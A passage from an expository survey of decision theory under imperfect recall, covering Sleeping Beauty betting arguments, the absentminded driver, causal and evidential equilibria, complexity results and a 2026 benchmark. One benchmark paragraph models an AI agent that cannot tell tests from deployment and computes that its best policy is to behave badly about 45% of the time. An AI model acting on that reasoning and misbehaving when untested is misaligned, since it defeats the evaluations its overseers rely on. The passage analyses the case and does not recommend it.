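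Schwarz then adds a side bet that costs 65 and pays 140 if the boxes are empty, which is a good bet for anyone. A causal reasoner who plays against her clone buys it, opens her box, and loses exactly 5 however the coin lands. Nobody would say her probabilities are wrong, since the coin is fair and both players are there either way. Keeping her box shut would have been worse, because the clone would still have opened the other one and her expected loss would have been 15. Schwarz concludes that a sure loss of this kind is not a sign of irrationality. The causal halfer's payoffs on waking have the same structure, with her other waking in the clone's place.

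The comparison works as a defence of someone who already has good reasons for being a halfer. But the box players lose because neither cares what happens to the other. If they pooled their money, each would see that opening a box changes the total by 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 80 = −10, and even causal reasoners would leave both boxes shut. Beauty's winnings and losses across her wakings are already pooled, yet the causal halfer still accepts the bets. The causal thirder refuses them, though she has no more control over her other waking than the halfer has. So Beauty's lack of control over her other waking can't fully explain the halfer's loss.

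### Shaw's game

If bets favour thirders who reason causally, it would be natural to look for a game that favours halfers. James Shaw designed one in 2013. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and at each waking she presses Left or Right. On heads, Left pays 400 and Right pays 200. On tails, she gets a single payment for the whole run:

- 200 if she presses Right all four times, or presses Left on Monday and Right at least once later;
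- 100 if she presses Left all four times, or presses Right on Monday and Left at least once later.

Shaw rules out randomising and has Beauty believe that people press the same button at every waking. Judged on Sunday, always pressing Left is worth 250 and always pressing Right is worth 200. A thirder gives probability 1/5 to each of the five possible wakings. If she expects to press Left at the others, Left is worth 160 to her now and Right is worth 180. If she expects to press Right at the others, Left is worth 180 and Right is worth 200. She presses Right in either case, and so earns less than she could have. A causal halfer gives heads probability 1/2, which makes the 400 payoff for heads likely enough that she presses Left, whatever she expects to do at her other wakings.

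Vincent Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, warns against taking this as a point in the halfer's favour. He describes a game with no coin toss, in which Beauty always wakes three times. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and 100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she does the same thing at both of the other wakings. Pressing Right now raises her payment from 200 to 300 if she presses Left at both, and from nothing to 100 if she presses Right at both. So a causal reasoner presses Right every time and gets 100, when she could have had 200 by never pressing it. Halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about in this game, since the number of wakings is fixed.

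He then adds a biased coin toss that gives Beauty a 99% chance of playing the game just described and a 1% chance of playing one that pays her 100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in both games, so she should be 99% confident that she is in the first, which leads her to press Right. If she were mistakenly 99% confident that she was in the second, she would press Left and earn about twice as much. The higher earnings wouldn't make her beliefs correct, because her mistake would just happen to offset a failure of coordination between her wakings.

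Shaw's thirder has the same problem, partly because she is not allowed to randomise. If she could, her best policy would be to press Right about 9% of the time, which is worth about 252. A causal thirder who expected to follow that policy at her other wakings would have no reason to depart from it now. Her position is much like that of the absentminded driver, who would stick to his best plan on reconsidering it only if he could randomise.

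### Additive games

Conitzer therefore looks at games where Beauty has nothing to coordinate across wakings. He calls a game additive if it meets two conditions. First, the initial coin toss alone settles how many times Beauty wakes and what she knows each time, so nothing she does at one waking affects the others. Second, her total payoff is a sum with one term for each waking, apart from a constant her choices cannot change, and each term depends only on the coin, the waking and what she does there. Ordinary bets are additive. Shaw's game is not, because the value of pressing Right on Thursday depends on the other days. The driver's trip is not additive either, because exiting at the first intersection prevents him from reaching the second.

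In every additive game, a causal thirder who does what looks best at each waking also gets the highest possible ex ante payoff. Because the payoffs add up, Beauty can treat each information set separately. Within an information set, the payoff at each possible waking is weighted in the Sunday total by the probability of the coin result that leads to that waking. A thirder's confidence that she is at that waking is proportional to the same probability. Her weights on waking therefore match her Sunday weights up to a common factor, so she ranks her options the same way.

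A halfer splits the probability of each coin result among the wakings that follow it, so she gives too little weight to each waking when there are several. Conitzer's example pays 3 for going Left on heads and 2 for going Right at each of the two wakings on tails. The causal halfer compares 1/2 × 3 with 1/2 × 2 and goes Left. Calculated on Sunday, the expected payoff is 1.5 for always going Left and 2 for always going Right.

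Hitchcock's argument looks like one case of a more general result. A set of bets that Beauty knows about in advance is an additive game if her betting doesn't affect when she wakes or how the other bets turn out. On average, a causal thirder does at least as well in such a game as she would by refusing every bet, so nobody can sell her a package of bets that is certain to lose.

### Staking a share of one's wealth

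Abramowitz's Beauty, who wants her wealth to grow, stakes a third of it on tails each time she wakes. To see why, suppose she bets a fraction *b* of her wealth at even odds. One experiment that lands heads and one that lands tails together multiply her wealth by (1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)², which is largest at *b* = 1/3, where it is about 1.19.

On Sunday, she works out her growth rate per experiment as

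1/2 log(1 − *b*) + log(1 + *b*),

because tails brings two bets. On waking, as a thirder, she works out her growth rate per bet as

1/3 log(1 − *b*) + 2/3 log(1 + *b*).

The first expression is 1.5 times the second, and 1.5 is the average number of wakings, so both have their peak at 1/3.

Abramowitz compares thirders with halfers but does not separate causal from evidential reasoning. A causal halfer thinks she faces one fair bet at even odds and stakes nothing, which avoids losses but forgoes growth. An evidential halfer counts the linked bet and stakes 1/3. An evidential thirder counts the extra waking twice and stakes 3/5, so that a heads and a tails together multiply her wealth by only about 1.02. Briggs's pairings recur here because, when stakes are fractions of wealth, the logarithm of Beauty's final wealth is a sum with one term for each bet. Measured that way, her bets form an additive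 game, so Conitzer's result applies.

Abramowitz also proves the result about Dutch books directly. Beauty now accepts a bet only if it makes her wealth grow. For a thirder, multiplying the growth conditions for the Sunday bet and the waking bet contradicts what a Dutch book would need, so none exists. For a halfer who takes each bet singly, one does. On Sunday she doubles her money on tails and loses slightly more than a third of it on heads. At each waking she gains half on heads and loses slightly less than a third on tails. She accepts both bets and ends up with slightly less than she started with on heads and about 8/9 of it on tails. An evidential halfer would refuse the waking bet, since her test is the same as the thirder's.

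Abramowitz illustrates the objection to maximising expected winnings with a coin game due to Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, in which heads multiplies your stake by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average result of a toss is 1.05 times the stake, but one heads and one tails together leave you with 0.9 times what you started with, so anyone who keeps staking everything they own is almost certain to end up with next to nothing. Expected winnings are a bad guide when the stakes are that large. Abramowitz adds that even fixed bets with a slight edge in Beauty's favour leave an "overwhelming chance of ruin", and that Beauty would therefore refuse Hitchcock's bets.

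Whether Beauty accepts the bets depends on how rich she is. If she has 10,000 and is a causal halfer who cares only about the growth of her wealth, she will accept the waking bet once the sweetener exceeds about half a cent, and the Sunday bet once it exceeds a little over one cent. With a two-cent sweetener on each bet, she accepts both and loses nearly 5 whichever way the coin lands. Even if she took independent bets like the waking one forever, and the chance of heads really was 1/2, her chance of ever going broke would be only about 2%. So the objection shows that Hitchcock's sweetener can't be arbitrarily small, but his argument still works. Abramowitz's bettor also still maximises an expectation, that of the logarithm of her wealth.

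### Does betting settle the credence?

Briggs thinks that once we know how to decide, we can use the bets to work out what to believe. On this view, causal reasoners should be thirders and evidential reasoners halfers. This makes how likely someone thinks it is that a coin landed heads depend on their theory of choice, which may seem odd. Briggs admits that this mixes practical with epistemic rationality, but replies that the usual arguments for having probabilities at all, including Dutch book arguments, mix them too.

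The table of four bettors suggests that Beauty's willingness to bet reveals only the product of a probability and a number of bets. A bookmaker who sees her refuse the 10/10 bet on heads can't tell whether she is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. The bets do show that refusing is the better policy, as both kinds of bettor know.

Conitzer also thinks the matter is open. A determined halfer can say that once she is awake, she should act on her current beliefs and stop caring about the Sunday total. To avoid this reply, he imagines a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives her winnings at once, in chocolate. Her choices would then reflect only her beliefs about her present waking. But he doubts this case would teach us much. To say whether the halfer or the thirder had done better, we would have to decide whether to count chocolate per waking or per experiment,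 which is close to their original disagreement.

One betting argument avoids the problem of linked bets. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, share some of the doubts about Hitchcock's book and offer a new book in support of 1/3. Beauty is told that it is Monday before she makes her second bet, so she makes that bet only once. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended 1/2, accepted that Beauty should raise her confidence in heads to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday. On that view, she will take a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails if she is offered a small extra payment. Combined with Hitchcock's Sunday bet, this loses her 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and whether she reasons causally or evidentially.

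This Dutch book works only against halfers who follow Lewis. Double halfers keep their confidence at 1/2 both before and after they learn that it is Monday, so they refuse the second bet. We need a different argument to choose between double halfers and thirders.

### Arguments that use no bets

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday morning, however the coin lands. In the dream she knows that she is dreaming and can reason as well as ever. The researchers then wake her, unless it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. While she dreams, she has no evidence about the coin, so she should still give heads probability 1/2. She doesn't know what day it is, so part of that 1/2 belongs to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When the researchers wake her, she can rule that possibility out,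 so her confidence in heads has to fall below 1/2. If she thought the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, she gave each of the four combinations of day and coin result probability 1/4. Waking leaves three equally likely combinations, only one of which includes heads, so her probability for heads becomes 1/3.

A halfer can reply that the original Beauty has no dreams. Ackermans answers that remembering a dream tells her nothing about the coin, since she would have had the dream whether it landed heads or tails. If what she should believe depends only on her evidence, the dream can't matter. And a Beauty who doesn't dream can still work out what she would have believed if she had. This argument seems persuasive against Lewis, who thought that Beauty's confidence should stay at 1/2 because she learned nothing relevant.

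Double halfers can escape by updating differently. On waking, they would move all the probability of "heads and Tuesday" to "heads and Monday", which keeps heads at 1/2. Ackermans thinks this rule gives absurd results elsewhere. In one example, you know it is June but not the date, and someone tosses a coin that will kill you within five seconds if it lands heads, unless today is the first of the month. If you are still alive after five seconds, ordinary updating puts the chance of heads at 1 in 31. The double halfer's rule keeps it at 1/2, so you should be at least that confident that it is the first of June, the only date on which you could have survived heads.

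Michael Titelbaum gives another argument against halfers, in which a friend rolls a die to decide whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she wakes and sees red, that shouldn't change her credence in heads. But Briggs shows that a halfer who updates on the fact that she sees red at some waking must drop to 1/3, because that fact is certain on tails and has only an even chance on heads. Similarly, if Beauty tosses a coin ten times whenever she wakes, she will almost certainly get a different sequence each time, and the halfer's credence moves close to 1/3. A thirder's credence stays at 1/3 in both cases. Briggs counts this as a weak reason for being a thirder, and so for causal over evidential decision theory.

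In another of Titelbaum's examples, the researchers also toss a coin on Tuesday, which has no effect on anything, and Beauty must decide on waking how confident to be that today's coin lands heads. A halfer who splits tails evenly between the two days gives 1/2 to Monday and heads, 1/4 to Monday and tails, and 1/4 to Tuesday. Her answer is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, even though the coin is fair. A thirder's answer is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Joel Pust replied that the result is no special embarrassment for halfers. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, disagrees, because double halfers must base their confidence about Monday's toss on the known chance of heads but deny that this chance determines their confidence about today's toss.

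The most developed recent defence of 1/2 is Schwarz (2025), *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. It argues that Beauty can't meet the standards of ideal rationality if the coin lands tails, because she is bound to forget whatever she learned on Monday, so she needs a fallback rule for updating her beliefs. An earlier post, Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, describes her beliefs as splitting in two on tails, so that any change she makes between Sunday and Monday also fixes what she believes on Tuesday. She should therefore choose, on Sunday, the rule that will make her beliefs as accurate as possible, on average, over the occasions when she applies it. She applies it once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with each of the two tails occasions given half the weight. The result is Lewis's position, in which her credence in heads is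 1/2 on waking and 2/3 once she knows it is Monday.

Here Beauty is choosing a policy for belief. Ackermans points out that the answer depends on details that ought not to matter. In Schwarz's version, Beauty forgets Monday only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version, she forgets Monday either way, so after heads she has to apply the same rule again on Wednesday, and the recommended confidence in heads becomes 1/3. In Elga's version, she forgets every waking, and it becomes 3/7. The problem is worse if Beauty wakes on a million days after tails but learns the date on all except the first two. The rule then makes her almost certain of heads whenever she doesn't know the date.

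Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over occasions that Beauty cannot tell apart. The repaired rule gives 1/2 in all three versions. It also gives halfers a principled reason to treat the dream as a different case, since a Beauty who dreams would still end up at 1/3. But if Beauty also cares how accurate she will be a few minutes later, after she learns that it is Monday, the best starting credence is about 0.42 on a common measure of accuracy. Halfers would have to explain why she should ignore those later beliefs.

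Briggs found that Beauty should be a thirder if she wants to minimise the total inaccuracy of her beliefs over all her wakings, and a halfer if she wants to minimise the average inaccuracy within each course of events. Monetary losses add up, so two losses of 10 leave her 20 poorer on Wednesday. It is much less clear whether being wrong twice about the same coin is worse than being wrong once.

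## When do choices made one instance at a time add up to the best policy?

In an additive game, a causal thirder who does what looks best at each waking also ends up with the best policy. Many problems with memory loss are not additive. The absentminded driver gets home only if he continues once and then exits, so the value of his choice at one intersection depends on what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein began a general theory of such problems in 1997, and Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed it in a 2022 working paper. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues connected the theory to the mathematics of finding the highest point on a curved surface, which helps explain when an agent can reach the best policy by improving one choice at a time and when it will get stuck at a worse one.

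### The ex ante value as a formula

To calculate a policy's ex ante value, or what it is worth in advance, we multiply the payoff from each possible course of events by the probability of that course, then add up the results. Each probability is a product of chances the agent can't influence, such as a coin's, and the probabilities with which the policy picks each act along the way. The ex ante value is therefore a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, with the driver's 4p − 3p² as a simple example.

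Tewolde and colleagues use a slightly richer example. An agent answers a question with L, C or R. If it answers R, it goes on to another question, which it answers with X or Y. If it answers L, it forgets having done so and faces the opening question again, and this time only R takes it on to the X-or-Y question. Once there, it can't tell whether it came by R alone or by L and then R. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, the sequence R, Y pays 1, and every other sequence pays nothing. If each letter stands for the probability of giving that answer, a policy is worth

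5LRX + RY.

To earn the 5, the agent has to give two different answers to the same question, so it needs to randomise. Its best policy is to answer L or R with equal probability and then X, which has an expected payoff of 5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/4.

### Two rules for where one is

An instance needs beliefs about its own position to check a policy while making one of the policy's choices. Piccione and Rubinstein's two rules for forming these beliefs are now known by names from the Sleeping Beauty debate.

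Generalised thirding weights each decision point by how often the agent visits it. Let r(h) be the probability that a run of the policy passes through decision point h. An instance at an information set then gives h the probability

r(h) ÷ (the sum of r over all points in the information set).

The sum is the expected number of visits, so it can be greater than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein justify the rule with long-run frequencies, like those in the driver's nine typical trips.

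Generalised double halving weights whole courses of events and ignores how many visits each one contains. If r(z) is the probability that the complete course of events z occurs, an instance gives z the probability

r(z) ÷ (the probability of reaching the information set at least once),

provided that z passes through the information set, and zero otherwise.

For Beauty, generalised thirding gives heads a probability of 1/3, as thirders do. Generalised double halving gives heads 1/2, and the probability stays at 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday, because every run of the experiment includes a Monday waking.

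The rules also disagree in the game with L, C and R. Suppose the agent follows its best policy and faces the opening question. It answers R straight away in half of all runs, so a double halfer gives the course of events R, X a probability of 1/2. Each run in the other half contains two visits to this question. One in three visits therefore belongs to a run of R, X, and a thirder gives it a probability of 1/3.

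### Two tests for a policy

The general theory pairs generalised thirding with causal decision theory (CDT) and generalised double halving with evidential decision theory (EDT). Briggs found that these pairings are safe from Dutch books, and each one yields a test.

A policy is a CDT equilibrium if no instance with thirder beliefs expects to gain by changing its own act while all other instances follow the policy. It is an EDT equilibrium if no instance with double-halfer beliefs expects to gain by changing what it does at every visit to its information set while following the policy at all others. Both tests apply only at information sets that the policy reaches with positive probability, because the belief formulas would divide by zero elsewhere.

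The tests differ only for absentminded agents. If an agent can never reach the same information set twice in one course of events, changing an act "just this once" is the same as changing it "at every visit". The belief rules then also agree, so a policy passes both tests or neither.

The main theorem, which Tewolde and colleagues credit to Oesterheld and Conitzer, is that every policy with the highest ex ante value is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium.

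A best policy passes the evidential test because what an agent does at an information set can't affect whether it gets there, since it has to arrive before it can act. So when an evidential double halfer considers a new lottery over acts, the denominator in the belief formula stays the same. The agent takes the ex ante value of the changed policy, subtracts whatever comes from runs that never reach the information set, and divides the result by a constant. It therefore ranks the lotteries exactly as a planner would. If a new lottery looked better to the instance, it would also have looked better at the start, and the original policy would not have been the best.

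### What a causal reasoner measures

The other half of the theorem depends on how the ex ante value responds to a small change in policy. Suppose the agent raises the probability of some act by δ at every visit to an information set. At each decision point h in the set, the change takes effect with probability r(h) × δ, and the agent's expected payoff is then the one that follows from taking that act at h. Multiplying each probability by its payoff and adding the results gives the change in the ex ante value, apart from a correction of order δ² for runs in which the change takes effect at two visits. This correction is negligible when δ is small.

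A causal thirder computes almost the same sum. For each h, it multiplies the probability of being at h by the expected payoff of taking the act there, assuming all its other visits follow the policy. The only difference is that its probability of being at h is r(h) divided by the expected number of visits. So the slope of the ex ante value in the direction of an act equals the expected number of visits times the value a causal thirder assigns to the act.

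The best policy in the L, C and R game is an example of this. The slopes for L and R, 5RX and 5LX + Y, both equal 5/2. An instance facing the opening question thinks there is a 2/3 chance that this is its first visit. On a first visit, answering L leads to a second visit and then an even chance of 5, so L is worth 2/3 × 5/2 = 5/3. On a second visit, answering R earns 5, so R is worth 1/3 × 5 = 5/3. Multiplying either value by the average number of visits, 1.5, gives the slope of 5/2.

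A causal thirder choosing the best act is therefore in effect looking for the act with the steepest slope, the one that would raise the ex ante value fastest if its probability were increased slightly. It has no reason to change its policy when every act it uses has the same slope and no unused act has a steeper one. Policies that meet this condition at every information set are called first-order optima, or KKT points after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, and Tewolde and colleagues proved that they are exactly the CDT equilibria. This also completes the proof of the theorem. At an EDT equilibrium, no change to the lottery at one information set, however small, can raise the ex ante value, so a causal thirder has no reason to deviate and the policy is also a CDT equilibrium.

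The causal calculation uses the slope at the current policy, so it is reliable only for small changes. In 2024 Tewolde and colleagues described it as a straight-line approximation and warned that it can give unreasonable values for large changes. For a driver who always continues, it gives always exiting a value of 3, but that policy pays 0. The calculation adds the gain from exiting only at the second intersection to the loss from exiting only at the first, and no policy can do both.

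Slopes are enough to find the best policy when the ex ante value is linear or concave, because any first-order optimum is then a global maximum. Additive games have linear values, which explains why causal thirders do so well in them. The driver's value is concave if he can use a coin to randomise.

Newcomb's problem can be another straight-line case. A predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and the agent may also take a visible thousand. CDT normally recommends taking both. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent who thinks it may be inside a simulation the predictor runs to decide whether to fill the box. If the simulation is accurate, and the simulated agent cares about the money the real one gets, then taking one box with probability p is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). This value always rises with p, so even a causal thirder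 takes only the opaque box.

### Policies that no instance would leave

The theorem does not work in reverse, and the L, C and R game contains a counterexample at each step.

| Policy | Ex ante value | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | yes | no | no |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| L or R equally, then X | 5/4 | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that always answers C and would answer X can't gain by changing just one answer. If it answers L once, it faces the opening question again, answers C as usual, and gets nothing. If it answers R once, it goes on to answer X and also gets nothing. The agent needs both an L and an R to earn the 5, and a causal reasoner controls only one of them. All the slopes are zero here, but the agent is not at a local maximum. If it gave L and R a probability of ε/2 each, it would earn 5ε²/4 on average. Because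 this gain is proportional to ε², the slope at ε = 0 is still zero.

An evidential reasoner can notice this gain, but only if it considers answering L or R at random on every visit. Always answering L and always answering R are both worth nothing with X, so a reasoner that compared only definite answers would stay with C.

Both kinds of reasoner can get stuck on the policy of R and then Y, which is worth 1, although another policy is worth 5/4. As long as the agent answers Y, a policy's value equals its probability of answering R, so the agent does best by always answering R. As long as it always answers R, it never produces the sequence L, R, X, so Y is better than X. To reach 5/4, the agent must change its answers to both questions together, but both kinds of reasoner test changes at only one information set at a time.

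An evidential reasoner could try to avoid this problem by treating its choice as evidence about its other information sets too, but according to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer's result on additive games would then no longer carry over to evidential halfers. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: Beauty wakes once and sees red paper, wakes once and sees blue, or wakes twice and sees each colour once. Left pays 3 if she wakes only once, and Right pays 2 at each waking if she wakes twice. The expected value of always choosing Left is 2/3 × 3 = 2, and that of always choosing Right is 1/3 × 4 ≈ 1.33.

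When she sees red, a double halfer gives probability 1/2 to each of the two remaining outcomes. Left is then worth 1.5. If she treats her choice as evidence only about red wakings, Right is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1, and she correctly chooses Left. But she would presumably reason the same way when she sees blue. If she takes that into account, Right is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, and she chooses the worse policy. The theorem therefore relies on a rather narrow version of EDT, in which an act is evidence only about the agent's other visits to the same information set.

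### The price of settling on the wrong plan

An agent can get stuck with a worse policy even if it isn't absentminded. In the earlier example, a forgetful agent chooses left or right twice and gets a payoff of 2 for going right both times. If we raise that payoff to λ, going left both times still yields 1 and going once each way still yields 0, so left-left passes both tests however large λ is. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best policy.

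One equilibrium is even worse than left-left. If the agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + λ) at each step, neither direction looks better at either step, and the policy is worth λ/(1 + λ), slightly less than 1. With λ = 100, the agent goes right about 1% of the time and earns about 0.99, when it could have earned 100.

Precommitment solves this problem because an agent that chooses both steps at the start can compare left-left with right-right directly. The agent doesn't need to force its later instances to do anything, because once they expect right-right, none of them has a reason to go left. Commitment only has to settle which plan they are all following. A causal halfer who buys a contract that cancels her bets, by contrast, is protecting herself from a temptation she will feel on waking.

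Halpern and Pass point out that an agent who works out the best plan afresh at each step may still need commitment when two plans are equally good. They use a symmetrical version of the case that Battigalli discussed. The agent learns which of two equally likely outcomes, left or right, has occurred, then either stops or goes on. If it goes on, it forgets the outcome and has to name it. The payoff is 2 for stopping, 3 for a correct answer and −6 for a wrong one.

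One best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and say "right". This plan and its mirror image are each worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 3 = 2.5. But an agent that has gone on and forgotten its plan doesn't know which answer the plan called for. If it has to guess, going on is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 6 = −1.5. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop in both cases, for a payoff of 2. Remembering the plan, even without remembering how the coin landed, therefore raises this agent's expected payoff from 2 to 2.5. A fixed habit of breaking ties in favour of "right" would do equally well if the agent could rely on having it at both steps.

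### When there is an opponent

With a single decision maker, there is always a best policy, so there is always an equilibrium of each kind. An opponent can remove that guarantee. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, put the absentminded driver in a police chase. The policeman waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits, and a camera at the second exit ensures that he catches her if she leaves there. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her. If she continues with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, her value is

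p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upwards whenever q is above zero, so she does best at one end, by always exiting or always continuing. But the policeman can beat either rule if he knows which one she follows. So no pair of policies is stable if each player can change their whole policy.

Lambert and colleagues proved that a stable pair always exists if each instance controls only its present act. They regard this as a point in favour of the causal test, since it allows predictions in every finite game. But a stable pair can include a policy that is not the driver's best response to the policeman. In one such equilibrium, the driver always exits and the policeman always waits at the first exit. If she continued once, she would leave at the second exit as usual, and the camera there would catch her. She would certainly escape if she continued at both exits, but no single instance controls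 both choices.

Lambert and colleagues accept that their approach suits only some situations. It assumes that a player can revise her plan at any time but can never commit to the revision. They cite a password game from Rubinstein's 1998 book in which the approach does not rule out an equilibrium that seems unrealistic. They recommend other concepts for situations where players have more control over what they will do later.

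### How hard it is to find the best policy

If an agent can get stuck by improving one choice at a time, a planner could instead look for the best policy at the outset. A computer can do this quickly for a single agent with perfect recall. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that people have failed to solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

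Tewolde and colleagues show this with a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three claims of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false". The aim is to choose values for the variables that make at least one claim in every clause correct. In the decision problem based on this puzzle, chance picks a clause and the agent is asked for the values of its three variables, one at a time. When it answers, the agent knows which variable it is being asked about, but not which clause chance picked or what it has already answered. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise.

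Since the agent can't tell clauses apart, a definite policy must assign one value to each variable. Some policy is worth exactly 1 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always find the best policy could solve every puzzle of this kind. The agent never meets the same variable twice in one run, so it is not absentminded, but forgetting its earlier answers is enough to make the problem hard.

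Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't make the problem much easier. If each clause has three different variables, an agent that answers at random satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. A theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles with a solution from puzzles in which no answers satisfy noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses. In 2024 Tewolde and colleagues used this result to show that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to determine the best achievable value to within a fixed margin smaller than 1/8.

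Finding the best policy in these problems is hard because almost any polynomial can be the ex ante value of a forgetful agent's policy. For example, suppose the polynomial is 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z are between 0 and 1 and are the agent's probabilities of choosing left at three different decisions. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. For 2x²y, the agent faces the x decision twice and the y decision once, and gets 4 if it chooses left every time. For 3xyz, it faces each of the three decisions once and loses 6 if it chooses left every time. Otherwise it gets nothing. The policy is worth 1/2 × 4x²y − 1/2 × 6xyz, so its value is 2x²y − 3xyz. A fast method for finding best policies would therefore be a fast method for maximising polynomials in general.

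Equilibria are easier to find, though how much easier depends on the precision required. With a coarse tolerance, computing time is allowed to grow as a power of the number of tolerance-sized pieces in the payoff range. With a fine tolerance, each extra digit of accuracy must add only modestly to the time.

| Task | Coarse tolerance | Fine tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy can reach a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
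| Find an EDT equilibrium, with a limited number of acts per decision | fast | PLS-complete |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | fast | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of search problems that always have a solution that can be reached by repeated improvement, though this may take an enormous number of steps. Computer scientists believe that CLS is the easier class. Under a standard assumption about complexity, finding an EDT equilibrium without a limit on the number of acts is hard even with a coarse tolerance.

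A CDT equilibrium is also easier to check. The causal value of a lottery is a weighted average of the values of its acts, so checking each definite act is enough. An evidential reasoner has to check every lottery, which means maximising a polynomial again.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It does seem a good reason to search for policies by following gradients. It is a weaker reason to accept the policy the search ends on, since C and then X is a CDT equilibrium that is easy to find but worth nothing. The best policy is always a CDT equilibrium, so deciding whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a given value is NP-hard.

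### A benchmark of 61 problems

Worst cases may be rare in practice. In 2026 Tewolde and colleagues built what they describe as the first benchmark for decisions under imperfect recall. It contains 61 problems from three families, with trees ranging from 86 points to about 23 million.

In the simulation problems, a tester runs an AI agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent can't tell a test from the real thing. In a small example, there is a 4/5 chance of a test, and if the agent passes, a 4/5 chance of one more. Bad behaviour in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g, its ex ante value is

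(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25) × (10 − 9g).

Always behaving well is worth 1, and always behaving badly is worth 2, because there is a 1/5 chance that nobody tests the agent. Its best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. But always behaving badly is a CDT equilibrium, because if the agent expects to behave badly at every other point, behaving well now is worth 1.8 and behaving badly is worth 2. A search that starts with the agent behaving well less than about 2% of the time will end at always behaving badly.

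In the detection problems, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as possible blood donors, and must forget anyone it finds unsuitable in order to protect their privacy. One version resembles Battleship played by someone who remembers hits but not misses. In the remaining family of problems, the computer generates the trees and payoffs at random.

The researchers compared three approaches. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the best policy and can prove that it has found it. The other two search for CDT equilibria. Gradient methods adjust the action probabilities in the direction that raises expected payoff. Regret matching keeps a running score of how much better each act would have done than the current lottery, then gives each act with a positive score a probability proportional to that score. Poker programs made regret matching famous, but researchers had rarely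 tried it outside games between two opponents. Most runs had a four-hour limit.

| Method | Finished | Best value found by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+, which resets negative scores to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Finishing was harder for Gurobi, which had to prove that no policy was better than the one it had found, while the other methods only had to come very close to a CDT equilibrium. Gurobi never finished on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with 540,000 points, its best policy after four hours was worth 6.41, while regret matching found one worth 8.54 in about 19 seconds.

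Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently outperforms gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude in speed. Their results support this for plain gradient descent, but the AMSGrad variant finished more often than any form of regret matching. AMSGrad had an advantage because the researchers tried 27 settings for it on each problem and reported the best one, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune. Regret matching still found the best value more often.

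The CDT equilibria that these methods found were often very good. In the main results, Gurobi completely solved six problems, all of them detection or simulation problems, and every other method reached the same value on all six. The other methods did less well on the random problems. On one with 42,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time with a policy worth 0.69, while the gradient and regret-matching methods reached values between 0.55 and 0.65. On another, with 35,000 points, Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00 and the others reached at most 0.95. Payoffs in this family never exceed 1, so Gurobi's policy was optimal to two decimal places, though Gurobi had not proved this when time ran out.

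The researchers also constructed problems on which every slope-following method they tested fails. In one, a policy with a single probability x is worth (x²⁰ − 0.1)² ÷ 0.1. The best choice is x = 1, which is worth 8.1, but as x rises from 0 the value falls until x is about 0.89, and only then rises. A search that starts from a random point has an 89% chance of ending at x = 0, where the policy is worth 0.1. A planner can reduce this risk by searching again from other starting points and keeping the best result. After twenty random starts, the chance that none has reached x = 1 is 10%. An instance that takes the rest of the policy as given and adjusts only its own act can start only from what its other instances are already doing.

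## Does the right bet depend on whether copies care about each other?

So far every policy has had a single value, because all the winnings went to one person or one team. Sleeping Beauty's winnings from each waking go into the same bank account, and the driver has only one home to get to. But two copies of a person may each keep their own winnings and not care what happens to the other. In that case, we can't say which policy is best over all the copies until we decide how to combine their gains.

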